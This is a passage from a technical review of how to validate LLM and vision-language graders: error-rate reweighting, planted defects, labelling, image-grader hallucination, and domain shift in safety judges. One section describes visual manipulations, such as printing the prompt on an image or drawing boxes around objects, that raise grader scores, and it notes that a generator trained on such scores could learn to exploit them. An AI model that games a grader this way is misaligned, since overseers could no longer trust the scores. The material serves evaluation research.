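To correct this, multiply each count by the number of outputs that each labelled case represents. That is 944/50, or 18.88, for accepted outputs and 56/50, or 1.12, for rejected ones. The reweighted rates are:

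TPR = (47 × 18.88) / (47 × 18.88 + 33 × 1.12) = 96%

TNR = (17 × 1.12) / (17 × 1.12 + 3 × 18.88) = 25%

The reweighted TNR depends heavily on the three invalid outputs found among the accepted ones. Finding one instead of three would double it from 25% to 50%, and finding five would lower it to 17%. Labeling more accepted outputs than rejected ones is usually better, as is calculating the margin of error by resampling each group separately. Applying the Wilson formula to 17 out of 20 would give an interval around the unweighted 85%, not the reweighted 25%.

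*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) validated a grader on 400 answers, 20 correct and 20 incorrect for each combination of five datasets and two targets. The original correctness labels came from the grader, so the answers were presumably chosen by its verdicts. It agreed with two human annotators 98.8% and 96.2% of the time. This is strong evidence about the balanced sample, but the error rates in use could be quite different. On one dataset, GPT-4o was right about 93% of the time. If one of the 20 accepted answers there were wrong and all 20 rejections were right, the sample would suggest a TNR of 95% (20 of 21), but reweighting to GPT-4o's 93% would lower it to 60%.

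Sampling by a label that doesn't depend on the grader avoids this problem. A team can test equal numbers of positive and negative cases and calculate the TPR and TNR directly. It then needs the real prevalence to calculate the accuracy or the expected pass rate.

### Planted defects and natural errors

Test cases with planted defects are easy to build, and the developer knows the right answer without asking an annotator. Usami and colleagues took this approach furthest with 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program, an equivalent program written differently, and a faulty version. They ran every program on every permitted input to confirm that the equivalents matched the correct programs and that each faulty version gave at least one wrong result.

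The planted faults were easier for graders than RewardBench's ordinary pairs. With the neutral prompts, gpt-oss-120b picked the correct program every time but the better RewardBench response 89% of the time. Qwen3.8 scored 96% on the programs and 91% on RewardBench. The two tests also differed in subject and instructions, and RewardBench's labels are less certain than program results, so we can't attribute the gap to planting alone.

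A defect's size also affects how often a grader detects it. In Usami and colleagues' test with five requirements, Llama 3.1 8B picked the better answer 61% of the time when that answer met one more requirement than the other, and 100% of the time when it met all five and the other met none. A developer can therefore raise or lower a grader's apparent skill by choosing bigger or smaller defects. Planted defects should vary in size, and their detection rate should be kept separate from the TNR on real outputs.

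Natural errors can also be harder to detect because a language model generated them as plausible output, and the grader, also a language model, may accept them for the same reason. All 14 graders of programming feedback missed the same quarter or more of the invalid items, a failure that random planted mistakes might not reveal. A direct comparison would plant errors of the same types as the natural ones in the same target's outputs and compare the detection rates. Until someone makes this comparison for a given task, planted errors can be used to check whether the grader recognises a known fault, but only natural errors can show how many it will miss in use.

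### Recording labels and disagreements

At least two people should label each case without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's labels. Chauhan and colleagues' annotators worked this way and agreed on 97.5% of answers, which was easier because they had reference answers to compare with. For each case, the record should contain:

- the source of the output and the version of the criterion,
- each person's original label,
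- the final label, who decided it and why,
- whether the case remained ambiguous.

Keeping the original labels alongside the final one lets a team calculate human agreement later and check whether the grader's errors fall on cases that also divided people. If people can't settle a case, it is better to mark it as ambiguous and report results with and without it than to force a label or delete it, since deletion makes the test easier in a way readers may not notice.

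Reviewing only the cases where the grader and the annotators disagree biases the result, because changing a label in those cases can only increase agreement. The reviewer should also see a random sample of cases where they agree, without being told which cases were disagreements. Using another language model to settle disagreements, as in the study of mostly-yes examples, is cheaper but can introduce errors that graders share into the labels.

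### A final set

Developers usually try several prompts and keep the one that scores best, which makes its score too high. Suppose ten prompts all have a true TNR of 80%, and each is tested on 15 negative cases. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would reject about 14 cases on average, for an apparent TNR of 94%. In practice the prompts share many errors, so the inflation is smaller, but estimating the chosen prompt's true TNR still requires fresh cases.

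Both versions of a matched pair should be on the same side of the split, as should all outputs from the same source. Usami and colleagues excluded previously used and near-identical prompts from a larger follow-up test of 485 prompts, and fixed the passing marks in advance.

The final set also needs enough cases of each important type, because a grader can pass overall and still be weak on one type. In that follow-up, the grader, Qwen3.5-35B, passed overall and picked the better response in 80% of comparisons with the strict prompt, but it did so in only 38% on prompts that required following precise instructions. Ties counted as failures, so the 38% doesn't mean that it usually preferred the worse response.

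### Screening graders without labels

Some teams have no expert labels when they start choosing a grader. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a series of checks for this situation and tries them on five graders of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The checks look for unusable scores, compare small local graders with two larger commercial ones, test for favouritism toward a model family and show whether the choice of target depends on the grader.

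The researchers found several problems without using any labels. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six test conditions. The researchers also compared the scores of 35 responses that ran to the length limit, mostly with repeated or unrelated text, with those of the other responses. Four graders scored the 35 much lower for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B gave both groups nearly the same average (0.98 against 0.99). GPT-6.1 Sol rated the 35 slightly more complete than the others.

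Disagreement between two graders can set a minimum on the error rate. If each response has a single right score, at least one grader is wrong whenever their scores differ. So if they disagree on a share d of responses, at least one grader must be wrong on d/2 or more of all responses. The two commercial graders gave the same correctness score only 44% of the time, so under that assumption one of them was wrong on at least 28% of responses, though the calculation doesn't identify which one.

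Agreement gives no such limit, and the comparison with the commercial graders was easy to pass on some criteria. For safety, the two commercial graders' rankings correlated at only 0.34, and a local grader passed if its own correlation with them was not clearly lower. Similarly, the favouritism test compares a grader with a control grader, so it would miss a preference that both share.

Screening can reject a broken or insensitive grader, but it can't establish that the remaining graders are accurate. The study proposes a final stage in which experts grade the responses independently, but nobody has carried it out. When experts become available, the sample they grade should include responses on which all the remaining graders agree, in case those graders share an error.

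## Do graders that look at images make the same errors?

Graders that look at images can be too lenient, too strict or inconsistent in the same ways as graders of text. They also have a further source of error, because they can reach a verdict from the text, or from what is usual in such scenes, without using the image. Developers use these graders, mostly vision-language models, to check a generated image against its prompt, to score a caption or answer about an image, and to choose the better of two images. (The grader in the video-question study did none of this, since it read only text.)

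### How a prompt becomes a score

Take the prompt "a red kettle to the left of two blue cups on a wooden table". A language model splits it into yes/no questions, and the grader answers each one while looking at the generated image. If the image has three cups, the answers should be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a kettle? | Yes |
| Is the kettle red? | Yes |
| Are there cups? | Yes |
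| Are there exactly two cups? | No |
| Are the cups blue? | Yes |
| Is the kettle to the left of the cups? | Yes |
| Is there a table? | Yes |
| Is the table wooden? | Yes |

Seven of eight answers match the prompt, so the image scores 87.5%. *TIFA* (2023), an early method of this kind, also scores an image by the share of questions on which the grader's answer matches the one the prompt implies. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a weight, calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each prompt, and then averages over prompts, so a prompt with 20 questions counts no more than one with two.

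Liang and colleagues compared their checklist with human experts on 2,000 pairs of images. When the checklist picked a winner, it matched the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% for a grader that reviewed the whole image and deducted points for faults. But the checklist's ranking of 16 image generators by average score had a 0.87 correlation with the human ranking, because many of the errors on single images averaged out. The researchers also point out that an image can satisfy every question and still look wrong as a whole.

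If the right answer to every question on a checklist is "yes", a program that always prints "yes" gives every image full marks. The polarity probe would expose this weakness. The prompt for writing questions in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) contains worked examples answered "yes", which could encourage an all-"yes" checklist. *DEPICT* (2026) answers each question once from the image and once from the prompt and scores how well the two answers agree, so a correct "no" can also earn credit.

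*EvalMuse-40K* (2024) builds a polarity probe into the score. The grader sees each question twice, once with the proposed answer "yes" and once with "no", and the score is

S = (P_T + 1 − P_F) / 2

P_T is the probability that the grader confirms the right answer, and P_F is the probability that it confirms the wrong one. A grader that confirms every answer with probability 0.9 scores 0.5 instead of 0.9.

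### Objects that aren't there

The best-known early test for answering without looking is POPE (2023), which asks whether a named object is in a picture. *ESC* (2026) describes its three sets, each with six questions on each of 500 images. Half of the questions in each set name an object that is present, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. The absent objects are random in one set, generally common in another, and in the hardest set are ones that often appear alongside what the picture shows. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene. A model that answers from what is usual in such scenes will say "yes".

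Published POPE scores may not be comparable, because researchers can read a "yes" or "no" from a model's output in several ways. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* surveyed published baselines and could not verify which method any of them used.

HallusionBench, from 2024, added questions with no image and questions with an edited image. According to *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), GPT-4V got 31.4% of the benchmark's question pairs right, and every other model scored below 16%.

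Those models were answering questions, not grading. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 more recent models as graders. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. Each grader then judged every answer from the image, without a reference. The published rates for five of them give these values of d' and c:

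| Grader | TPR | TNR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 61.5% | 1.60 | −0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5% | 35.4% | 0.94 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92.9% | 17.7% | 0.54 | −1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.4% | 28.1% | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 39.3% | 66.7% | 0.16 | +0.35 |

The 14 graders averaged a TPR of 77% and a TNR of 42%. On the hallucination-prone pictures the TNR was 51%, so even there the graders accepted about half of the wrong answers. Qwen3-VL-2B had the highest TNR, but it rejected right answers almost as often as wrong ones. GPT-5.4 mini was grading its own answers, which probably helps explain why it accepted 82% of the wrong ones. The errors were detectable, because Cai and colleagues had removed every question that GPT-5.4 with extended thinking got wrong.

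They then attached an explanation to each answer. A plain justification lowered the average TNR by 12.7 points and raised the average TPR by 10.7. The threshold moved toward acceptance by 0.39, with no clear change in average d'. Longer reasoning traces and deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect. Empty filler moved the threshold slightly toward rejection, and an explanation copied from another question made all 14 graders much stricter. The leniency therefore seems to come from text that supports the particular answer.

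The overseers of restaurant recommendations became stricter when they saw a trace, but they had been told to verify the assistant's claims, so the difference may not be due to images. Two image graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also exceptions and rejected slightly more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. If a target will explain its answers in real use, the validation cases should include explanations too.

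### Removing or swapping the image

A direct check on whether a grader uses the image is to take it away, or replace it, and see whether the score falls. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, did both with 26 models that scored responses from 1 to 10. They measured the fall as the average of

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

where y is the score with the real image and ŷ the score after the change. They left out cases where y was already 1. A fall from 9 to 7 gives 0.25, and a fall to the minimum gives 1.

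| Grader (all with reasoning except GPT-4.1 mini) | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 |

For a response that first scored 9, a value of 0.19 means a score of about 7.5 when the image is black. Black images and swapped images also reveal different faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually detected when the image contradicted the response but often gave good scores when the image was black. A team that tested it only with swapped images would miss the second problem.

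The formula ignores increases, so random variation alone gives a value above zero. GPT-4.1 mini's 0.05 may therefore be mostly noise, and repeating the test with the original image would show how much of it is. Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, raising its black-image value from 0.11 to 0.39, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the ordinary one (0.18 against 0.34).

The reverse control adds an irrelevant image to a text-only task, which should not change the verdict. Lee and colleagues measured stability on a scale where 1 means no change, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.93 with reasoning and 0.81 without it. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) also reports that irrelevant images make verdicts on text less stable, in a test where graders were instructed in the guidelines to disregard the image.

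### A probe on one image

A developer can combine these controls with the polarity probe. Suppose the image shows a red kettle. The grader answers four questions in separate calls and may reply "yes", "no" or "cannot tell":

1. Is the kettle red?
2. Is the kettle blue?
3. Is it incorrect that the kettle is red?
4. Is it incorrect that the kettle is blue?

The developer repeats the questions with an edited copy in which the kettle is blue, and again with no image. The table gives the answers in order (Y for yes, N for no):

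| Likely explanation | Red kettle | Blue kettle | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the image and notices when it is missing | Y N N Y | N Y Y N | Cannot tell |
| Uses the image but guesses without one | Y N N Y | N Y Y N | Y N N Y |
| Answers from the prompt or from habit | Y N N Y | Y N N Y | Y N N Y |
| Accepts any colour | Y Y N N | Y Y N N | Y Y N N |
| Prefers the word "yes" | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y |
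| Uses the image but ignores the negation | Y N Y N | N Y N Y | Cannot tell |

The top three graders appear equally good when tested only on the original image. Only testing on the edited copy shows which one ignores the image. The grader that accepts any colour would also pass a polarity probe on question 1, because it always reverses its answer correctly.

To tell whether an error comes from the prompt or from habit, the developer can leave out the prompt or choose an object with a usual colour. A grader that calls a blue banana yellow when no prompt mentions yellow is answering from habit. An edited copy is a harder test than an unrelated picture because only the attribute has changed. Random "yes" or "no" guesses give the right four answers once in 16 attempts on average, so one image is not enough for a diagnosis. The developer should run the probe on dozens of images and count how often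 each pattern of answers appears.

### Planted defects in "Seeing Isn't Believing"

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of what image graders miss. It used 600 requests for text about an image and 750 prompts for generating an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the text and Gemini 3 Pro Image made the images. The same two models then tried to add defects to copies of these outputs, and people sorted the changes into 3,097 real defects and 992 harmless edits.

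| Output | Type of defect | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Visual grounding | 500 | A dalmatian becomes a labrador |
| Text | Semantic interpretation | 178 | Diwali lamps become candles |
| Text | Visual reasoning | 388 | A 15% increase becomes 12% |
| Text | Long-form writing | 187 | Moonlight in a daytime scene |
| Image | Visual fidelity | 510 | A red car becomes blue |
| Image | Scene coherence | 525 | Realistic people in a flat cartoon |
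| Image | Physical plausibility | 477 | Shadows point toward the light |
| Image | Text in the picture | 332 | A sign reads "COEFEE" |

The graders were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They scored outputs one at a time, compared the original with the altered copy in both orders, or scored the copy with the original as a reference. For the first two methods, some prompts also listed separate axes, such as accuracy and completeness, or added a rubric or rules.

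Khan and colleagues count a defect as missed if the grader gives the altered copy the same single score as the original, doesn't choose only the original in a comparison, or gives the altered copy full marks when it is shown beside the reference. With a plain prompt and single scores, graders missed 32% to 44% of defects in text and 46% to 55% in images. When graders compared two outputs along separate axes, they missed 12% to 16% in text and 18% to 26% in images. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend structured comparison.

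The results for harmless edits weaken that recommendation. The next table shows the share of altered outputs that graders reacted to, averaged over the four graders. A grader reacts if it changes its score, prefers one output in a comparison (the original, when the copy has a defect), or gives less than full marks when grading against a reference.

| Format | Defects in text | Harmless edits to text | Defects in images | Harmless edits to images |
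|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain | 60% | 54% | 48% | 38% |
| Single score, axes | 72% | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| Comparison, plain | 84% | 85% | 67% | 72% |
| Comparison, axes | 86% | 85% | 77% | 86% |
| With reference | 81% | 77% | 73% | 66% |

Graders catch more defects when they compare two outputs, but they also prefer one of two equally good outputs about as often as they catch a defect, even though the prompt lets them declare a tie. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that comparison is the least stable format on harmless edits. Single scores are hardly better at separating defects from harmless edits. GPT-5.4 with axes and a rubric changed its score for about 74% of the texts with defects and 74% of those with harmless edits.

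This doesn't prove that the graders can't detect the defects. The measure for single scores counts any change as a detection, even a higher score. Scores may fall further or more often for real defects than for harmless edits. Many harmless edits also began as attempts to plant a defect, so some may make the output slightly worse. Reporting how often the score fell, separately for defects and harmless edits, would resolve most of the doubt.

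Graders' performance also depended on the type of defect. When scoring single texts, they had the most trouble with visual grounding and semantic interpretation, where a fluent sentence contains one wrong detail. Comparison helped a lot with both. In images, physical plausibility was the hardest type for both single scores and comparisons, and scene coherence was the easiest. Graders given a reference found errors in written signs particularly hard to catch. Liang and colleagues warn that vision-language models asked to read text in a picture often "imagine" the correct spelling.

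The choice of reference also affects the result. A different but correct reference image reduced the share of defects Gemini missed from 21.7% to 16.5%, and the share Qwen missed from 27.8% to 17.3%. The defective image was an edited copy of the original reference, so the two probably looked alike enough to hide the defect. However, a reference that looks different may also lead graders to take marks off correct images, and Khan and colleagues don't report checking for this. For text, a new reference slightly increased the misses.

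More reasoning did not consistently help. Graders sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest defects in most comparisons, but it had written the original texts and the instructions for the defects.

### Visual changes that raise scores

A grader can also react to changes that have nothing to do with the prompt. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, made 500 images with DALL-E 3, many of them from altered prompts so that they matched the original only partly. Eight graders scored how well each image matched. The researchers then changed the images in ways that did not improve the match, and the graders scored them again. This table gives the average change in points for five graders, calculated from the published scores:

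| Grader | Original average | Prompt printed on image | Boxes around objects | Black border | Brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.25 | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.21 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.82 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

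(The figures for boxes leave out outdoor scenes, which had no objects to mark.)

Printing the prompt on the image raised the average score for every grader in every kind of scene. The paper reports the increases as percentages, which look large when the original score is low. For example, GPT-4o's score for indoor scenes with boxes rose by 80%, from 1.14 to 2.05. Printing a single keyword and adjusting the contrast mostly raised scores slightly. The words "Reference Image" raised LLaVA's average by 0.28 but hardly affected the other four. A beauty filter lowered scores for four of the eight graders.

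The smallest changes may be noise, because the main results include no baseline from repeated runs. Hwang and colleagues count any increase in an average as a successful attack, and report success in 65% of combinations for GPT-4o-mini and 68% for GPT-4o. If the attacks had no effect, random fluctuation would still make about half of them count as successes. The evidence is much stronger for the printed prompt, and for boxes with GPT-4o.

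Warning the grader to ignore superficial changes made little difference. For GPT-4.1-mini, a black border raised scores by 10.4% with the standard prompt, 10.1% with the warning and 7.4% with step-by-step reasoning. The effect also persisted when the grader compared images. Hwang and colleagues generated a second set of images from the same prompts, and in four of the five kinds of scene, the first set won no more often than the second. After they applied the most effective change to the first set, it won more often in all four.

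These weaknesses matter more when developers use the grader's verdicts to train the target. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a yes/no checklist grader as part of the reward for an image generator. If such a grader gives higher scores to images with the prompt printed on them, training could lead the generator to print the prompt. A developer can easily test for this by adding a border, a caption or a box to images with known labels and measuring how the TPR and TNR change.

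### Refusals by image graders

Khan and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues don't report refusal rates in their main results, so those results can't show how often image graders decline to judge photographs of people or medical images. Some scoring rules would also hide refusals. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) lets the grader answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", treats malformed replies as "irrelevant" and by default counts "irrelevant" as 0. A refusal in ordinary text would therefore probably be scored like a failed check.

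If a grader mostly refuses realistic faces, a team using this rule could wrongly conclude that the generator is bad at faces, and training on the score would make the generator less likely to draw them. Teams that grade portraits, scans or pictures of injuries should include such images in the validation set and count refusals separately for each kind.

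## Does a validated grader stay valid in a new domain?

A team may validate a grader on chatbot replies in English and later use it on legal essays, medical images or a newer model's replies. Domain shift is any such change in subject, target, language, medium or type of output between validation and use. Some shifts leave the grader's TPR and TNR unchanged, while others make them much worse. A team can't tell which has happened from the grader's verdicts alone, so it needs labelled outputs from the new domain.

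### What can change

| Change | Example | Effect on TPR and TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Valid feedback falls from 90% to 60%, with the same kinds of mistakes | None |
| Kind of output | Long reports replace short answers | Either can change |
| Meaning of the criterion | Feedback must now avoid giving away the solution | Either can change, even if the outputs don't |
| Expertise needed | Errors in tax law replace errors in arithmetic | TNR usually falls, and TPR may too |

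A change in prevalence alone leaves a grader's TPR and TNR unchanged, but it affects how far a team can trust an acceptance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a grader with a fixed TPR of 90% and TNR of 70% while the share of correct answers in the labelled set varies from 25% to 75%. With those rates, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 50% to 90%.

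Prevalence rarely changes alone, though. Suppose a target's 100 bad outputs include 60 obvious errors, of which the grader catches 90%, and 40 subtle ones, of which it catches 20%. Its TNR is 62%. If a new version of the target makes only 10 obvious errors but still makes 40 subtle ones, the TNR drops to 34%, even though the grader catches each kind of error at the same rate as before.

The outputs can also change while the prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that a new target may answer identical prompts at a different length or in a style that the grader scores more highly. For each target, it checks whether the average human score differs from the average predicted from the grader's scores. A difference of zero is a good sign, but it can also occur when errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) concludes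 that one set of measured error rates can be used for several targets only if the rates are effectively the same for each. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the rates differed enough that correcting one AI agent's scores with error rates measured on another raised the average error in comparisons between agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

A new criterion can change a grader's true positive and true negative rates even when the outputs it grades stay the same. If the instructors of a programming course decide that feedback must not give away the solution, accurate comments that reveal it become negative cases. A grader with the old rubric still accepts them, so its true negative rate falls. Rewriting the rubric may fix this.

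A grader's lack of expertise is harder to fix. A fluent error in tax law looks right to anyone who doesn't know the rule, so a grader may accept it. The grader may also reject a correct answer that looks odd. Human annotators without the right training make the same mistakes, so their labels are also less certain in specialised domains.

### Safety graders on new targets

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The researchers randomly chose 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and gave them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in one plain form and four adversarial ones. They expected three kinds of shift to affect the graders: adversarial requests may distort the models' output, each model has its own style, and some categories of harm are harder to recognise than others.

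People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted outputs rated 3 or higher as harmful. For the main comparison they used 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of target and type of request, so random guessing would score 50%.

The graders' average accuracy over all 100 requests was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy depended on the combination of target model and request type. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Each combination has an average of about 137 outputs, so this difference is roughly two standard errors. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Accuracy also differed between individual requests and between harm categories, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation.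 It averaged 70% on the 41 requests that the graders judged best, but the researchers picked those requests by accuracy on the same data, so it would probably be lower on a fresh sample.

Changing the pass mark would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the type of request, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using several graders did not solve the problem either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

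These figures measure the graders' accuracy only on outputs that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People labelled only those outputs because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. Every harmless output in the labelled set was therefore a StrongREJECT false positive. Suppose a target produces 1,000 outputs and StrongREJECT flags 100. A second grader that classifies 55% of those 100 and 98% of the other 900 correctly has an overall accuracy of about 94%. A grader can therefore be near chance on the flagged outputs and still reach the high agreement that earlier studies reported on ordinary test sets.

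The study therefore can't show how much of the drop from those earlier figures comes from domain shift and how much from the selection of hard cases. To separate them, the researchers would have had to screen ordinary outputs in the same way and test the graders on those too. The differences between targets within the study are better evidence of a shift, since the screening and the balance of labels were the same for every target. The results also matter to anyone who acts on a grader's flags, because only about 22% of the labelled outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmful. That figure is based on the published counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs, since the published percentages seem to be swapped.

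The number of attempts can also change what a score means. Many safety evaluations count a target as having failed on a request if the grader flags any of its responses. A grader with a TNR of 90% wrongly flags one harmless response in ten. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one of 20 harmless responses to the same request 88% of the time. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

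### Model-written legal solutions

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared solutions by different kinds of author, with the subject and rubric held fixed. The researchers selected three solutions to each of 15 exam-style cases in German law: one by a person working unaided, one by a person using AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers scored every solution out of 100 without knowing who wrote it. GPT-5.4-mini graded the same solutions with the same rubric and a reference solution.

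| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the reviewers' average | Human-written, including AI-assisted (30) | Model-written (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average size of the error, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Average difference, in points | −0.01 | −0.47 |

They also tested whether the grader could replace a reviewer. For each reviewer, they checked whether the grader's scores were at least as close as that reviewer's to the other reviewers' scores, allowing the grader a small margin because it costs less. The grader could replace three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, which was enough to pass, but none on model-written solutions.

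The fall to zero means less than it seems to, because each reviewer had scored only about nine model-written solutions, so the grader would have needed a nearly perfect record to pass. But a measure that doesn't depend on significance also fell. The grader was at least as close to the other reviewers as the reviewer it would replace in 62% of comparisons on human-written solutions and 41% on model-written ones. The correlations are too uncertain to settle the matter, because a correlation of 0.64 across 15 solutions is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

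Noisy human scores probably don't explain the fall. The reviewers' average score had a reliability of 0.87 on model-written solutions and 0.88 on unaided human ones, where 1 is perfect. Reliability was lower (0.71) on AI-assisted solutions, which Nagl and colleagues count as human-written. But reviewers who agree could still share an error, such as giving too much credit for fluent prose.

Five other graders scored the same solutions, and two of them shifted in a different way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions 6.8 points above the reviewers on average and model-written ones 18.2 points above. The standard deviation of its differences from the reviewers fell from 15.3 to 8.4 points, so it scored model-written work too high but fairly consistently so. A higher pass mark might fix most of that. Qwen3.5-397B's average excess over the reviewers' scores rose from 8.7 to 16.7 points.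 GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average error, but its scores were widely scattered. A team therefore can't use one grader's response to a new kind of output to predict another's.

### Why a change in the share of correct answers can't approve a grader

Some graders return a probability that an answer is correct. Developers often recalibrate these probabilities by fitting a curve to labelled data, so that answers given 0.8 are right 80% of the time. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a curve fitted in one domain works in another. Its 13 graders judged answers from small language models in eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and code, with 40 questions each. Fixed rules rather than people determined which answers were correct, though a small model decided borderline cases in two domains.

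A tempting warning sign is a change in the share of correct answers, which Afrin and Shihab call the accuracy gap. (The accuracy is that of the target, so the gap is a difference in prevalence.) Their test compares this gap with the change in the grader's average recalibrated probability. If the first is much larger than the second, the probabilities must be wrong in the new domain:

calibration error ≥ |π_new − π_old| − |μ_new − μ_old| − |π_old − μ_old|

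π is the share of correct answers, and μ is the average recalibrated probability. Calibration error is the average distance between the probability the grader gives and the true share of correct answers at that probability. Suppose π and μ are both 0.80 in the original domain, but in the new domain π is 0.50 and μ is 0.75. The calibration error in the new domain is then at least 0.30 − 0.05 − 0 = 0.25, so a team that tolerates an error of 0.10 should reject the curve.

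A small gap between a grader's average probability and the share of correct answers doesn't justify approving the grader for a new domain. Suppose a grader gives half of the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. In the original domain, 25% of the first half and 75% of the second half are correct, so the grader is perfectly calibrated. In the new domain, these shares are reversed. Half of all answers are still correct and the average probability is still 0.5, so the gap is zero. But every probability is off by 0.5, and the grader gives higher probabilities to the answers that are less likely to be correct.

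Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration from unlabelled data in the new domain without further assumptions. For example, if a grader gives every new answer the same score, the data look identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct, so any single estimate of that share is wrong by at least 25 points in one of these cases.

In practice, the test hardly ever rejected anything because it subtracts a margin for sampling error, and with 16 labels that margin is larger than any plausible gap. In simulations where the truth was known, it detected none of the bad curves with 256 labels and only 13% with 1,024. The gap was also a weak predictor of the change in error after recalibration. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 on answers from another model.

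Labels from the new domain were more useful for fitting a new curve. The next table shows how often recalibration made the eight main graders' probabilities worse. Temperature scaling makes all probabilities more or less extreme by one factor, while Platt scaling can also shift them up or down.

| Method | Fitted in another domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
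| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab's summary contrasts the 9% with the 34%, but those figures come from different methods as well as different data. Switching to temperature scaling gives most of that improvement without new labels. The 16 labels clearly seem to help Platt scaling, but for temperature scaling the difference is small and the intervals overlap widely. Transfer was also riskier for better graders. For four newer open models, Platt scaling from another domain made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers.

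The study also shows that real domains rarely differ only in prevalence. One method assumes that only prevalence differs. It improved the probabilities in artificial data built to fit that assumption, but made them worse in 49% of transfers between real domains. Another method gives more weight to original cases that resemble the new ones. It also worked in artificial data, but had no effect between real domains because their questions hardly overlapped.

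Recalibration of this kind can't improve a grader's discrimination, because it changes the scores without reordering the answers. Temperature scaling doesn't change yes/no verdicts if the pass mark is 0.5, because it never moves a probability across that point. Platt scaling can change verdicts at that pass mark. In one test, a Platt curve fitted on the other seven domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and increased the loss from the resulting decisions.

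### Counselling ratings that transferred

*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its graders assessed people rather than AI outputs, but they also had to work across domains. The study used 195 role-played conversations: 57 medical consultations about tick bites, 53 about vaccination and 85 parent-teacher meetings. An expert had rated each one from 1 to 5.

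Four small LLM graders read the transcripts and scored particular skills, such as paraphrasing, without seeing the expert's rating. A regression model trained on two of the collections then combined these scores to predict the overall ratings in the third. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.47 when the model was trained on conversations from the same collection. When both correlations were measured on the same small groups of conversations, they were practically equal, so moving to a new domain apparently did not make the predictions worse.

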